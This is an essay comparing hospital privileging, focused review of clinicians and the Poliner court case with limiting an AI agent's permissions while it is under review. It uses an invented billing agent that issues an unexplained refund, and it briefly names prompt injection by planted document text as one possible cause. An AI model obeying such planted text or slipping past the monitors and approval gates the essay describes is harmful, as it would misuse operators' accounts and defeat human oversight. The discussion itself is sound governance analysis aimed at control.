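# Restricting an AI Agent's Authority While It Is Under Review: Lessons from Hospital Privileging

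## Clinical privileges and AI agent permissions

A clinical privilege is a hospital's permission for a named clinician to perform a named service or procedure there. A surgeon may hold privileges for gallbladder removal and hernia repair at one hospital, for hernia repair alone at another, and none at a third. Because the hospital grants the permission, it can also narrow it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it, sometimes before anyone has established that the clinician did anything wrong.

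Organisations that run AI agents face much the same decision. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts rather than only producing text. A draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as capable of "taking action with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". If an agent does something harmful and unexplained, its operator must decide what it may keep doing during the investigation. Hospitals have written procedures for that period, but it is much less clear how well those procedures suit software.

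Two invented cases illustrate the comparison. In the first, a surgeon with an unremarkable record injures a patient's bile duct during a routine gallbladder removal. The cause could be poor technique, unusual anatomy, faulty equipment or bad luck, and nobody knows which on the day it happens. In the second, an AI agent handles billing at a clinic, where it reads treatment records, drafts invoices and issues refunds. One night it refunds $4,000 to a patient who had paid nothing. The model may have made a mistake, a record may have been wrong, or an employee may have given a careless instruction. The cause could also be prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in a document so that the agent treats it as a command.

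### Licence, credentials and privileges

In the United States, a surgeon needs a licence, verified credentials and privileges before she operates in a hospital. The licence comes from a state medical board and is so broad that, in principle, it would also let her treat psychosis or read X-rays. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Position Statement on Practice Drift* (2016), it covers "the full breadth of medicine", and physicians may expand, narrow or alter their field as they see fit. The Federation calls the licences "undifferentiated" because states do not license by specialty.

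Credentialing is how a hospital checks a clinician's qualifications. The *VISN Summary Report* (2025), an inspection report from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General (OIG), defines credentials as "documented evidence of licensure, education, training, experience, or other qualifications". MedPro Group's *Credentialing and Privileging* (2020), a malpractice insurer's guideline, advises hospitals to confirm each item with whoever issued it and to accept copies only if that fails.

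Privileging then determines what she may do at this hospital without supervision. MedPro Group recommends basing privileges on the setting as well as the person, because the same procedure can carry a different risk in an office than in a hospital. Privileges also expire. The insurer recommends renewing them at least every two years, while VA Palo Alto Health Care System's *Bylaws, Rules, and Regulations of the Medical Staff* (2023) allow up to three. NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020) summarises the federal requirement that practitioners work within the scope of their privileges.

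The surgeon requests specific privileges in writing, and her department chair (called a service chief at VA hospitals) makes a recommendation based on her training and record. At some hospitals, a credentials committee then examines the file. Next, the medical executive committee, which acts for the hospital's whole medical staff, recommends for or against, and the governing board makes the final decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 482.12 Condition of participation* (2015) makes the governing body legally responsible for the hospital's conduct and requires it to appoint medical staff after considering the recommendations of existing members. At a VA hospital, the facility director decides instead of a board, and at VA Palo Alto Health Care System the director has 30 calendar days to act on the committee's recommendation.

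### Permissions and least privilege

A permission is a technical grant that lets an agent use a given tool, account or dataset. Like a privilege, it comes from the organisation and can change while the agent stays the same. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) makes this separation explicit for medicine. In its design, an agent may propose the next step, but a surrounding layer of software determines whether the step may go ahead, what evidence it needs and when a clinician must intervene. The paper treats autonomy as a "bounded, revocable permission" rather than a fixed trait of the model.

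The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege, which means granting only what the task needs. The billing agent needs to read the treatment records of patients it bills, but not to edit them or see the payroll. Teams often grant too much access at the start. Microsoft's security guidance on agents describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick, then adds write access without rethinking the role when the job grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds. Permissions that look harmless one at a time can also be risky in combination. An agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can link data across all of them and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. In this account, nobody reviewed the full list of permissions as a hospital department chair would.

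Microsoft's proposed remedy is much like a hospital's list of named procedures. Microsoft recommends roles built around small tasks, separate roles for reading and making changes, and an explicit list of permitted tools. An agent that needs more permissions for one job should get them only for that job and lose them automatically afterward.

Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable" at deployment, but they leave the question open. Hospitals face the same difficulty, and they handle it with a list of privileges and an exception for emergencies. At VA Palo Alto Health Care System, any member of the medical staff may give emergency care within the scope of their licence to save a life or prevent serious harm, and hands the patient over once the danger has passed. The exception relies on the clinician's judgement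 about what counts as an emergency. An agent's closest equivalent is temporary elevation of its permissions, which is granted by someone else or under a rule fixed in advance.

The word "credentials" means different things in hospitals and in computing. A surgeon's credentials are evidence of her qualifications, while an agent's are the keys and tokens it uses to prove its identity to other systems. Revoking an agent's credentials therefore locks it out of those systems without implying anything about its competence. Revoking them is also different from telling the agent to stop, and Microsoft warns against relying on prompts where access needs a hard limit. After the $4,000 refund, an agent told to issue no more refunds would still have the refund tool, and whatever made it misuse the tool would remain uncorrected.

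### From record review to revocation

A hospital has many options between leaving a surgeon alone and ending her career there, and most of them have a technical counterpart for AI agents. In either setting, an approval gate is a rule that an action takes effect only after a reviewer has approved it. Retrospective review means checking actions after they have taken effect.

| Hospital measure | What happens to the surgeon | Agent equivalent | What happens to the billing agent |
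|---|---|---|---|
| Record review | A colleague reads her charts after the operations | Log review | Staff read the refund log the next morning |
| Observation | A colleague watches her operate | Live monitoring | A person or a program follows each step as it happens |
| Required consultation | She must consult a second surgeon before operating | Second reviewer | Another person or model checks each proposed refund |
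| Approval gate | She may not start until a colleague approves the case | Human approval per action | No refund leaves until an employee approves it |
| Removal of one privilege | She stops removing gallbladders and still repairs hernias | Removal of one tool | It loses the refund tool and still drafts invoices |
| Summary suspension | She stops at once, and the hearing comes afterwards | Revoked credentials | Its keys stop working and it can reach nothing |
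| Revocation | The hospital ends her privileges | Withdrawal of the model | The operator stops using the model |

The hospital column follows official practice fairly closely. The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) is a federal record of adverse actions against clinicians, and its *Code Lists* (2026) includes separate codes for mandatory proctoring, mandatory concurring consultation, limits on certain procedures, summary suspension and revocation. The order is only rough. Requiring a consultant to concur is very much like an approval gate. Losing the privilege to perform one procedure matters little to most general surgeons, but it could nearly end the practice of a surgeon who performs only that procedure. Summary suspension can also be partial, as at VA Palo Alto Health Care System, where the director may suspend all or some of a practitioner's privileges.

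Several of the lighter measures are forms of proctoring, in which a colleague assesses a clinician's work before, during or after a procedure. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Clinical Proctoring* (2019) distinguishes a proctor, who observes and evaluates and traditionally takes no part in the care, from a preceptor, who teaches and keeps primary responsibility for the patient. The bylaws at VA Palo Alto Health Care System similarly treat the arrangement as supervision once the observer has to exercise control or teach skills, and supervision may count as a reduction of privileges.

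Hospitals must report only some forms of proctoring. NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* defines a restriction, in essence, as the loss of a practitioner's ability to exercise independent judgement after a professional review of competence or conduct. If the surgeon cannot operate unless a proctor is present or approves, she is under a restriction, and the hospital must report it once it has lasted more than 30 days. The hospital does not have to report a proctor who only reads her records afterwards, because that is not a restriction.

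That boundary shifts for software. A surgeon who needs an observer in the room has to wait when no observer is free. A monitoring program runs all night, so live monitoring need not slow the billing agent, and it restricts the agent's authority only if the monitor can block an action. But if a person had to approve each refund, the agent would work only as fast as that person.

The heavier measures need preparation. When the surgeon's privileges stop, VA Palo Alto Health Care System requires the service chief or chief of staff to arrange other cover for her patients immediately. If the clinic stopped its agent, it would similarly need someone else to send invoices. It would also need to be able to switch off that agent without affecting others, and Microsoft notes that revocation is "slow and incomplete" when several agents share secrets. Microsoft's guidance recommends testing the shutdown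 and the reversal of bad actions like any other feature.

The last row of the table is the least exact comparison. A surgeon who loses her privileges at one hospital keeps her licence until a state board acts, and she may still hold privileges elsewhere. Many agents can run on one model, so withdrawing the model stops all of them, including those that never issued a refund. Deleting one agent would be closer to what a hospital does.

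### Newcomers, suspicion and findings

A measure by itself is little evidence of why someone chose it. For example, a surgeon who must have a proctor for 60 days might have the same working day whether or not the hospital has to report her to the NPDB. If she has just joined and the hospital assigns a proctor to every newcomer, it should not report her. If the hospital assigns the proctor after assessing her professional competence, and she cannot operate without the proctor's presence or approval, it must report her.

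A clinician new to a hospital has provisional authority because the hospital lacks evidence about her work there, not because anyone suspects her of anything. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes the same approach for clinical AI and calls it "graduated authority". The system begins by checking the output of a fixed, rule-based core against the patient's circumstances and flagging discrepancies. It takes a more active role only after its reliability has been sufficiently confirmed, and even then only within defined uses and under supervision. Utah's AI prescribing pilots follow this general pattern by granting authority in stages.

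Restriction after suspicion begins with a specific concern about someone who already holds authority. NPDB's *Q&A* gives the example of a hospital that, before making any finding, summarily suspends a physician to allow time for a full investigation of alleged gross negligence. NPDB treats summary suspensions differently from other actions because the practitioner's procedural rights come after the suspension takes effect, and the usual justification is imminent danger to patients.

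Punishment follows a finding, and it can use the same tools. NPDB gives the example of a 12-month suspension followed by five months in which the physician must consult and obtain a department chair's approval before exercising privileges. On their own, those five months could look like a newcomer's probation. It is hard to say what punishment would mean for an agent. An operator that withdraws a model after a finding is protecting its customers and perhaps warning the vendor.

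A focused review is a time-limited evaluation of how a clinician performs particular privileges. VA OIG notes that hospitals conduct these reviews both when they hire someone and when leaders doubt a clinician's safety. The bylaws at VA Palo Alto Health Care System state that a focused review for cause is neither an adverse action nor an investigation. NPDB's broader definition, which governs reporting, ​counts a formal, targeted process about one practitioner's competence as an investigation, whatever the bylaws call it. The difference matters if the surgeon gives up her privileges during the review, because the hospital must report a surrender under investigation even though it need not report the investigation itself.

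VA Palo Alto Health Care System automatically suspends privileges for some reasons unrelated to competence, such as overdue medical records or extended leave. Similarly, an agent loses access when a token expires.

The reason for any restriction on the billing agent should therefore be recorded next to the setting. Someone reading only the access settings couldn't tell an approval gate on refunds during the agent's first month from one added the morning after the $4,000 refund, though only the second suggests that the agent was at fault.

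### Trigger, interim restriction, review and exit

Cases of restricted authority are easier to compare when each is divided into the same four parts. The trigger is the event or threshold that starts a focused review or a restriction. The interim restriction limits authority before anyone has established the facts. The review is the attempt to establish them. The exit is the decision that ends the interim restriction by restoring authority, permanently reducing it or removing it.

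The evidence that can trigger a summary suspension varies in kind and quality. VA OIG (2024), a report on a VA hospital in Hampton, Virginia, quotes a VA procedure under which a suspension may follow from focused reviews, routine reviews (the continuing collection of performance data on every privileged clinician), reports by clinical colleagues, patient complaints or internal reviews. A patient complaint can therefore start the same process as a year of performance data.

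Suppose the surgeon with the bile duct injury works at VA Palo Alto Health Care System. Her supervisor would normally make a preliminary inquiry. If the chief of staff thinks patients may be in imminent danger, the director can immediately suspend her gallbladder privilege and leave her other privileges in place. Her notice may give her 14 days to respond in writing. One or more impartial reviewers, from another VA hospital if necessary, then examine her care, typically within 30 days. The medical executive committee receives their report within another 45 days and recommends no action, a focused review for cause, a reduction of privileges or revocation. A suspension that lasts through this whole process will usually exceed 30 days, at which point the hospital has to report it, so even a surgeon the review clears may be listed in the data bank for some time.

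The billing agent's case could be over within a day. After an alert that a refund matches no payment, the operator removes the refund tool but lets the agent keep drafting invoices. Engineers then reconstruct the night's events from the logs. Microsoft describes a failure similar to poor charting in hospitals, in which the log records which tool ran but not who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it fell within the intended scope. Without those details, the engineers may never learn whether the model erred or an employee told it to issue the refund.

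The NPDB has separate codes for restoring privileges completely, conditionally or partially, and for refusing to restore them. The operator has similar choices when deciding whether to lift a restriction on an agent. It could return the refund tool without new conditions, require approval for its use, cap refunds at $100, or continue to withhold the tool. A step-down moves the agent to a lower level of authority, and a step-up moves it to a higher one.

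Some restrictions have no end date. NPDB reports that hospitals list a significant share of their privileging actions as "indefinite", so the practitioner has to show that she no longer needs the restriction. Microsoft describes the opposite problem in software, where temporary access becomes permanent if it has no expiry date. A surgeon has good reason to press for the end of an open-ended restriction, but for the billing agent, a staff member has to remember that the restriction exists.

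## How a hospital runs a focused review of a clinician

A surgeon who joins an accredited US hospital starts under focused review, regardless of her reputation. The Joint Commission (2025), a private body whose accreditation can satisfy Medicare's requirements for hospitals, requires a period of review for "all initially requested privileges". Hospitals must also have criteria for evaluating clinicians already on staff when concerns arise about the safety or quality of their care.

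The two uses of focused review began separately. Hospitals had long called review after a concern "peer review", a term the Joint Commission dropped in 2004, according to its compliance guide *Standards BoosterPak for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation/Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE/OPPE)* (2013). Review of every new privilege became compulsory in January 2008.

### What the standard requires

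The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows "no exemption based on board certification, documented experience, or reputation". The rule also covers existing staff who want to do something new. A surgeon who has removed gallbladders at a hospital for ten years must be reviewed as a newcomer would be if she wants to operate with a robot. The review starts on the day she receives the privilege, even if the privilege is temporary and the governing board has yet to meet. Hospitals may give a lighter review to someone with a documented record or someone who trained in their own residency programme, but they can't skip it.

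The medical staff must clearly define what triggers a review, which can be a single incident or a trend in a clinician's practice. It must apply its criteria consistently to all clinicians. The monitoring plan has to suit the particular privilege, since a check that works for diabetes care may reveal little about robotic surgery. The hospital also needs a way to decide how long monitoring lasts and when someone from outside must do it.

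The standard doesn't specify a sample size, a length of review or a complication rate that should cause concern. Each hospital chooses its own, so one could read three charts and another thirty, and both could comply.

The standard on focused review, which older policies and guides call MS.08.01.01, has been MS.18.02.01 since January 2026. The standard on routine review changed from MS.08.01.03 to MS.18.02.03. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the wider rewrite cut the hospital manual from 1,551 requirements to 774. In *Accreditation 360* (2025), a Joint Commission webinar on the new manual, the presenters told hospitals that the medical staff chapter introduced no new concepts and that expectations were unchanged.

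The new list, however, omits the old standard's note that a decision to monitor one privilege should not affect a clinician's other privileges in good standing. For the surgeon with the bile duct injury, that note protected her privilege to repair hernias. The omission may mean little, because the Joint Commission moved the detail behind some deleted requirements into the guide its inspectors use.

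### Reviewing a newcomer

The policy at a North Carolina hospital, AdventHealth Hendersonville's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation [FPPE]* (2021), requires a review of at least five of a new clinician's charts in the first six months. Staff from the quality or medical staff office read the charts first, using hospital-wide criteria and criteria the department chair has chosen for the specialty. The credentials committee decides whether the clinician also needs a proctor and, if so, how many cases the proctor must assess.

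The office then places the documents in a sealed envelope for the department chair, who has 21 days to complete the review. If the surgeon has met every threshold, the chair can recommend that she move to routine review. If there is a problem, the chair can ask for more review and choose what kind. The surgeon sees the documents and the recommendation, and the credentials committee decides whether to continue, limit or revoke her privileges.

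Other hospitals use much the same process with different numbers. *Premier Health's Focused Professional Practice Evaluation Process* (Bowling, 2024) describes an Ohio health system that reviews three charts within 90 days. The University of Kansas Hospital relies more on proctors and requires the same proctoring for all applicants in a specialty (*Focused Professional Practice Evaluation for Granting Privileges (FPPE)*, 2020).

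| | AdventHealth Hendersonville | Premier Health | University of Kansas Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample for a new privilege | At least five charts | Three charts | A number of cases set by specialty, or whatever arises in the period |
| Period | First six months | 90 days | Three months, where the specialty uses a period |
| If there are too few cases | No rule in the policy | The chair files a summary at 90 days and every 120 days after that | The service chief or credentials committee can extend the review; provisional status ends within two years |
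| Who decides the exit | Credentials committee | Credentials committee, with the medical executive committee's approval | Governing board, after recommendations from the service chief and two committees |

The Joint Commission's 2013 guide suggests reviewing the first 5, 10 or 20 cases, or one to three months of work. Counting cases suits rare procedures, because a month might pass without one. For a busy clinician, a year of focused review could produce more material than anyone has time to read. Premier Health's three charts are fewer than the guide's smallest example of five.

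### Triggers for a clinician already in practice

Many of the concerns that lead to a focused review come from routine review. AdventHealth Hendersonville examines data on every privileged clinician at least once every eight months, and a focused review can follow if the results suggest a need for one. A focused review can also follow if peer reviewers identify "a single untoward event or a pattern of inappropriate performance", or if the clinician's error results in a sentinel event (roughly, an unexpected event that kills or seriously harms a patient).

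The sentinel event trigger is awkward to apply to the bile duct injury. The injury is serious, but it meets the trigger only if someone has already attributed it to the surgeon's error, and the review itself should establish the cause. The "untoward event" trigger is easier to use because peer reviewers must still decide whether the case looks bad enough, but they don't have to settle its cause.

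The Joint Commission's 2013 guide gives examples of more measurable triggers, including elevated infection rates, rising numbers of patients who return to surgery, complaints, and a set number of unfavorable peer reviews. For routine data, it suggests thresholds "such as three instances in three months".

A count like that is simple to apply, but it doesn't adjust for how much work someone does. Suppose a busy surgeon performs 100 operations in three months with a 1% complication rate, and a colleague performs 10 with a 10% rate. Each can expect one complication, and their chances of reaching three are similar, at about 8% for the busy surgeon and 7% for the colleague, although the colleague's patients face ten times the risk.

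At the hospital described in *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, the routine review file can include patient and family grievances and behavioural incidents, and the goal is fewer than one of each. A single grievance or incident can therefore put a clinician outside the goal, though it need not lead to a focused review.

*The Joint Commission 2024 Medical Staff Update* (Even, 2024) lists the requirement to define triggers among the ten medical staff requirements that inspectors cited most often in 2023. Some hospitals had no clearly defined triggers, and in other cases a clinician met a trigger and nobody acted. According to Vargas, the requirement was no longer in the top ten in 2024 or 2025, but the ranking doesn't show whether hospitals improved or other failures became more common.

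### From trigger to exit

Suppose peer reviewers at AdventHealth Hendersonville flag the bile duct case. The department chair, or a reviewer the chair designates, works with the hospital's performance improvement committee to decide what the review will cover and how long it will last. The five-chart minimum applies only to new privileges, so they could examine any number of operations. The committee also decides whether to use an outside reviewer, which it might do if the potential local reviewers compete with the surgeon for patients.

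If the concerns persist, the committee takes the case and a performance improvement plan to the chair and the medical executive committee. The plan must have a completion date and measures specific to the event that triggered the review. In this case it might require extra training, followed by ten gallbladder removals under observation. If the surgeon completes the plan successfully, she returns to routine review. If she doesn't, the medical executive committee decides what happens next. The policy sets no deadline for that decision and doesn't list the options.

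This procedure doesn't determine whether she may keep removing gallbladders during the review. Hospitals often cover that decision in a different part of their rules. Memorial Health's *Credentials Policy* (2025), which governs Springfield Memorial Hospital in Illinois, has separate procedures for professional practice evaluation, precautionary suspension or restriction, investigations and hearings. The Joint Commission also has a separate standard for hearings, MS.18.04.01, which requires a fair hearing process for decisions to reduce, suspend or revoke privileges, and a hearing committee that includes impartial peers.

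A surgeon can keep her full authority throughout a focused review, or lose a privilege before the review begins. Colleagues who recommend a restriction have some legal protection, which the cardiologist in *Poliner v. Texas Health* challenged.

Reporting duties may also depend on the type of review. Under AdventHealth Hendersonville's policy, routine review does not place a clinician "under investigation" for reporting purposes, but the policy has no such provision for focused review.

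### Three kinds of proctoring

The University of Kansas Hospital classifies proctoring by when the assessment takes place. In prospective evaluation, the surgeon takes an examination, works through a simulation, or presents a case and her planned treatment for agreement before she acts. In concurrent proctoring, a colleague watches the procedure or follows the patient's care during the hospital stay. In retrospective evaluation, the proctor reads the records after the care has ended and may interview staff who were involved.

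Each method would show something different about the surgeon whose patient had a bile duct injury. A prospective discussion might catch a poor decision to operate but would not show her technique. A proctor in the operating room could see whether she identified the duct before cutting. A colleague reading the operative note afterwards would rely heavily on her own account. Only prospective and concurrent proctoring can protect the patient whose case is being assessed.

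At the Kansas hospital, a proctor must be in good standing and hold privileges in the relevant specialty. Very few people may qualify, and some of them may be friends or rivals of the clinician under review. The hospital may use an outside reviewer if nobody on staff has similar privileges, if it can't resolve a conflict of interest, or if internal reviews reach conflicting conclusions. It may also use one if the review involves a new technique or a possible malpractice suit. The clinician may ask the service chief for a different proctor if disagreements threaten her chance of completing the review successfully.

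It is less clear whether a proctor may intervene. Under the Kansas policy, a proctor is typically an evaluator, "not a consultant or mentor". A proctor who sees a risk of imminent harm must immediately report it to the service chief or another hospital authority, and the chief settles any disagreement about the right care. The policy does not cover cases where reporting would take too long, such as when the surgeon is about to cut the wrong duct. At VA Palo Alto Health Care System, a proctor who took over would become a supervisor.

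The rule has to be clearer for software. If a program monitors the billing agent, the operator has to decide beforehand whether that program can block a refund or only raise an alert.

### What five clean charts can show

If a clinician makes an error in a proportion *p* of her cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen charts contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, reviewers can rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Reviewers who find no errors in five charts therefore can't rule out an error rate of 45%, because (1 − 0.45)⁵ is just over 0.05.

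| Charts reviewed, all clean | Highest error rate still compatible at the 95% level | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 10% | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 1% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

A surgeon who errs in one case out of five would have a one-in-three chance of passing AdventHealth Hendersonville's minimum review with a perfect record. Her chance would be slightly better than even at Premier Health, with three charts. Reviewers would need 299 clean charts to rule out an error rate above 1%.

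These figures assume that reviewers choose charts at random, that one error does not make another more likely, and that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only half, five clean charts would be compatible with a true error rate of 90%. The selection may not be random either, since Premier Health's staff look for three "appropriate" cases, according to Bowling.

A review of five charts can still reveal a habit. If a surgeon omits an essential note in 80% of her cases, the chance that all five charts include it is about 1 in 3,000. An experienced colleague who reviews one difficult case can also learn a good deal about her judgement that a count of errors would miss. The Joint Commission similarly warns in its guidance that numerical data may show only whether information is present, and it recommends also asking whether the tests and procedures were appropriate.

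A review of a few charts can easily miss rare, serious complications. If the surgeon injured a bile duct in one of every fifty gallbladder removals, five charts would include no such injury 90% of the time. A clean review of five charts after her first injury would therefore be very weak evidence that she is safe.

The billing clinic could check far more of its agent's work. An employee might review 59 refunds in a day, and a program could compare every refund with its payment record. But the agent's errors would be less likely to be independent, because one malformed record or planted instruction could produce a run of bad refunds and then none for weeks.

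### Clinicians with few cases

A surgeon who performs a procedure four times a year would take almost 15 years to produce 59 charts. Sequential tests, which reassess the evidence after every case, can make better use of a small number of cases, but low volume still limits them.

The Joint Commission's 2013 guide treats a small caseload alone as a possible trigger for focused review, because a clinician who seldom performs a procedure may lose the skill. It also says that "zero data is data". A record with no infections might belong to an excellent surgeon or to one who has not operated. If a clinician hasn't used a privilege, the hospital can withdraw it, suspend it until she asks for it back, begin a focused review when she next performs the procedure, or leave the privilege in place because patients need the service.

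When a hospital has only a small sample of cases, it can group very similar procedures. Ten cases from the group may then count as evidence of competence in all of its procedures, provided the reviewers look at more than one type. The Joint Commission accepts data from another hospital only as a supplement. The hospital still has to collect its own data because a surgeon's results depend partly on the staff and equipment around her.

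Under Premier Health's rules, a surgeon who rarely operates there could spend more than a year under focused review and still not produce three suitable charts. Her department chair would file repeated summaries during that time, and she would keep the privilege throughout.

### Evidence that reviews find poor performance

Inspectors often find that hospitals don't carry out reviews. According to Vargas, inspectors found that hospitals had not met medical staff requirements in 973 of 2,076 surveys in 2025. Some hospitals had never begun a focused review for a new clinician, some had left one unfinished, and some had used a generic form that did not assess the privileges in question. In routine reviews, some departments relied on a chief's subjective opinion, and some hospitals had no data for clinicians with few or no cases.

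These findings do not show how often a completed review identifies a poor clinician. Bowling writes that focused review improves patient safety, but gives no outcome figures. The closest evidence comes from Canadian medical regulators, whose programmes differ from hospital privileging.

In Alberta, the regulator screens doctors with multisource feedback, which consists of questionnaires filled in by patients, colleagues and others. *Family physician practice visits arising from the Alberta Physician Achievement Review* examined reports on assessors' visits to 51 family doctors whom the screening had flagged. The visits found problems with medical records in 90% of cases, with patient assessment in 76% and with treatment in 86%. The questionnaires had evidently led assessors to doctors with clinical problems, even though they might seem better suited to detecting poor manners. But the study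 covered only flagged doctors, so it can't show how often visits to unflagged doctors would have found the same problems.

Ontario provides a rough comparison because its regulator selects doctors at random. *Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane’s validity framework* reports that about 1,700 of the province's 30,000 active doctors have a peer assessment each year. A trained assessor from the same specialty spends half a day reviewing records and interviewing the doctor. In 2016, 93% of those assessed needed no follow-up. The two provinces used different methods and defined a problem differently, so the difference between their figures would not measure how well Alberta's screening works.

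Ontario's figure helps show what would happen if a hospital screened every clinician by reviewing five charts. Suppose 70 of 1,000 clinicians make errors in 20% of their cases and the other 930 make them in 2%. If the hospital flagged anyone with at least one error in five charts, it would flag about 47 of the first group and 89 of the second. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged clinicians would belong to the safer group, and 23 of the 70 with high error rates would pass. Requiring two errors would spare most of the safer clinicians but miss many more of those with high error rates. The Joint Commission's 2013 guide advises hospitals to balance false positives against false negatives, and suggests that indicators may be too insensitive if routine review never identifies anyone.

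A false positive can harm the clinician and possibly patients. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* reports a survey in which 62.3% of physicians who answered the question said the process was applied inconsistently, and only five respondents saw benefits for patient care. These are physicians' own accounts, some from people who believed a sham review had ended their careers, so the survey is better evidence of distrust than of how often reviews go wrong.

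In the same survey, 57% reported avoiding complex cases. If the surgeon with the bile duct injury responded to a review by accepting only simple gallbladder removals, her next five charts would probably look better even if her technique had not changed.

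## Poliner v. Texas Health: restricting a cardiologist before the facts were known

In May 1998, Presbyterian Hospital of Dallas barred the cardiologist Lawrence Poliner from its catheterisation laboratory while colleagues investigated his work. The department chair responsible later testified that he hadn't known whether Poliner was a danger to patients and had wanted to find out. A jury awarded Poliner more than $360 million. In 2008 a federal appeals court reversed the judgment, and he got nothing from the hospital or the chair.

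The outcome depended on the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, a federal law that protects hospitals and reviewers from damages if they act reasonably when restricting a doctor's privileges. Writing for the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems*, Higginbotham (2008) explained how that protection works before the facts are known.

### The cases that raised concern

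Poliner specialised in finding and opening blocked heart arteries using thin tubes threaded through the blood vessels. He had a solo practice, more than 20 years of experience and an apparently clean record. On 12 May 1998 he treated a heart attack patient, whom the court calls Patient 36, by opening a partly blocked artery. He missed a second artery that was completely blocked. Another doctor saw it on a monitor in the control room, and Poliner later wrote in the chart that it was "obvious" from the films. The patient then bled internally and went into shock. A critical care specialist testified that without his intervention the patient could have died within an hour.

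James Knochel, who chaired the internal medicine department, heard about the case the next day. The hospital's risk committee had already referred four of Poliner's earlier cases to the department, which had cleared him in one. The other three, all from late 1997, had little in common. In one, Poliner had reused a puncture site that nurses thought urine and blood might have contaminated. In another, he had responded by phone rather than in person when a patient developed stroke-like symptoms at 2 a.m. In the third, he had chosen to catheterise an 88-year-old woman, who died during the procedure.

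Patient 36 brought the total to four questionable cases in about eight months. The opinion doesn't include how many procedures Poliner performed in that time, so it is hard to say how unusual four is.

### Consent under threat of suspension

The hospital's bylaws provided two ways to restrict Poliner immediately. Summary suspension was for a doctor whose failings posed a "present danger to the health of his patients". An "abeyance" put certain privileges on hold for up to 15 days while colleagues investigated, but only if the doctor agreed. The department could extend an abeyance by 14 days, for a total of 29, just short of the point at which a hospital must report a restriction to the NPDB.

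Knochel met Poliner late on 13 May and asked him to accept an abeyance of his catheterisation privileges. When Poliner asked about his options, Knochel told him the alternative was suspension. The letter arrived the next afternoon with a 5 p.m. deadline. Poliner wanted time to consult a lawyer, Knochel refused, and Poliner signed.

Knochel had not established grounds to carry out the threat. In *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas quotes his testimony that he and his colleagues had not determined that Poliner was a present threat: "That is why we asked for an abeyance to investigate it". The bylaws were poorly suited to this situation because a chair who suspected danger but couldn't yet show it needed the doctor's consent to an abeyance, and a doctor who expects to be suspended if he refuses is hardly free to refuse.

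### The review, the suspension and the return

Knochel appointed six cardiologists, who reviewed a sample of 44 of Poliner's cases and found substandard care in either 26 or 29 of them. The records conflict on the number, but the court thought the difference unimportant.

The review of 44 cases was far stronger evidence than a review of five charts. If the sample was random and the reviewers judged every case correctly, 26 out of 44 would put the true rate of substandard care between roughly 44% and 72%. But the court's account doesn't mention anyone applying the same standard to other cardiologists' cases, so some of the criticism may reflect strict reviewers.

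The department's advisory committee met on 27 May, the thirteenth day of the abeyance. It recommended an extension, a review of Poliner's echocardiograms (ultrasound images of the heart) and an outside review. Poliner signed the extension on 29 May, again facing suspension if he refused. He met the committee on 11 June, after the hospital refused him more time to study the files. The next day the committee voted unanimously to suspend his catheterisation and echocardiography privileges, and Knochel suspended them.

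The suspension lasted about five months, partly because of Poliner's own choices. He waited four weeks to request a hearing, did not ask for the expedited hearing available to him, and later sought a postponement. In November a hearing committee upheld the suspension on the evidence available in June, but recommended restoring his privileges on the condition that another cardiologist agree beforehand that each of his next 30 procedures was justified.

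The hospital's medical board accepted the condition, then replaced it about a month later. Under the new arrangement, an outside reviewer would assess the 30 cases afterwards, along with at least 30 comparable cases from other cardiologists. The cases no longer needed approval beforehand, and the review now included the comparison that seems to have been missing in May.

### What the 1986 Act protects

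In *HCQIA Does Not Provide Adequate Due Process Protection, Improve Healthcare Quality*, Ho traces the Act partly to a dispute in Astoria, Oregon. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, set up his own practice instead of joining the main group at the city's only hospital. His competitors began reviewing his work, and he resigned. He won $2.28 million in an antitrust suit. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1986, and the Supreme Court reinstated it in 1988.

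Benson, Benson and Stein (2016), in *Hospital Quality Improvement*, argue that the obvious lesson was that competitors can abuse reviews. Congress was more worried about the lawsuits. Its findings in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* include that the threat of damages "unreasonably discourages physicians from participating in effective professional peer review". It therefore gave hospitals and reviewers immunity from damages if they restrict a doctor's privileges:

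1. in the reasonable belief that doing so will further good patient care;
2. after making a reasonable effort to find out what happened;
3. after giving the doctor proper notice and a hearing, or using other procedures that are fair in the circumstances; and
4. in the reasonable belief that the facts known after that effort warrant the action.

Courts presume that the hospital met all four conditions. To defeat immunity, the doctor must show that the hospital probably failed to meet at least one. Even when immunity applies, it does not cover civil rights claims or prevent a doctor from seeking a court order against the hospital.

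The U.S. Code also describes a hearing that automatically satisfies the third condition. The hospital must give its reasons, allow the doctor at least 30 days to request a hearing, and give at least 30 days' notice of the date. Hearing officers and panel members may not compete directly with the doctor for business. The doctor can bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence, and must receive a written decision that gives reasons. A hospital that departs from this model may still have acted fairly.

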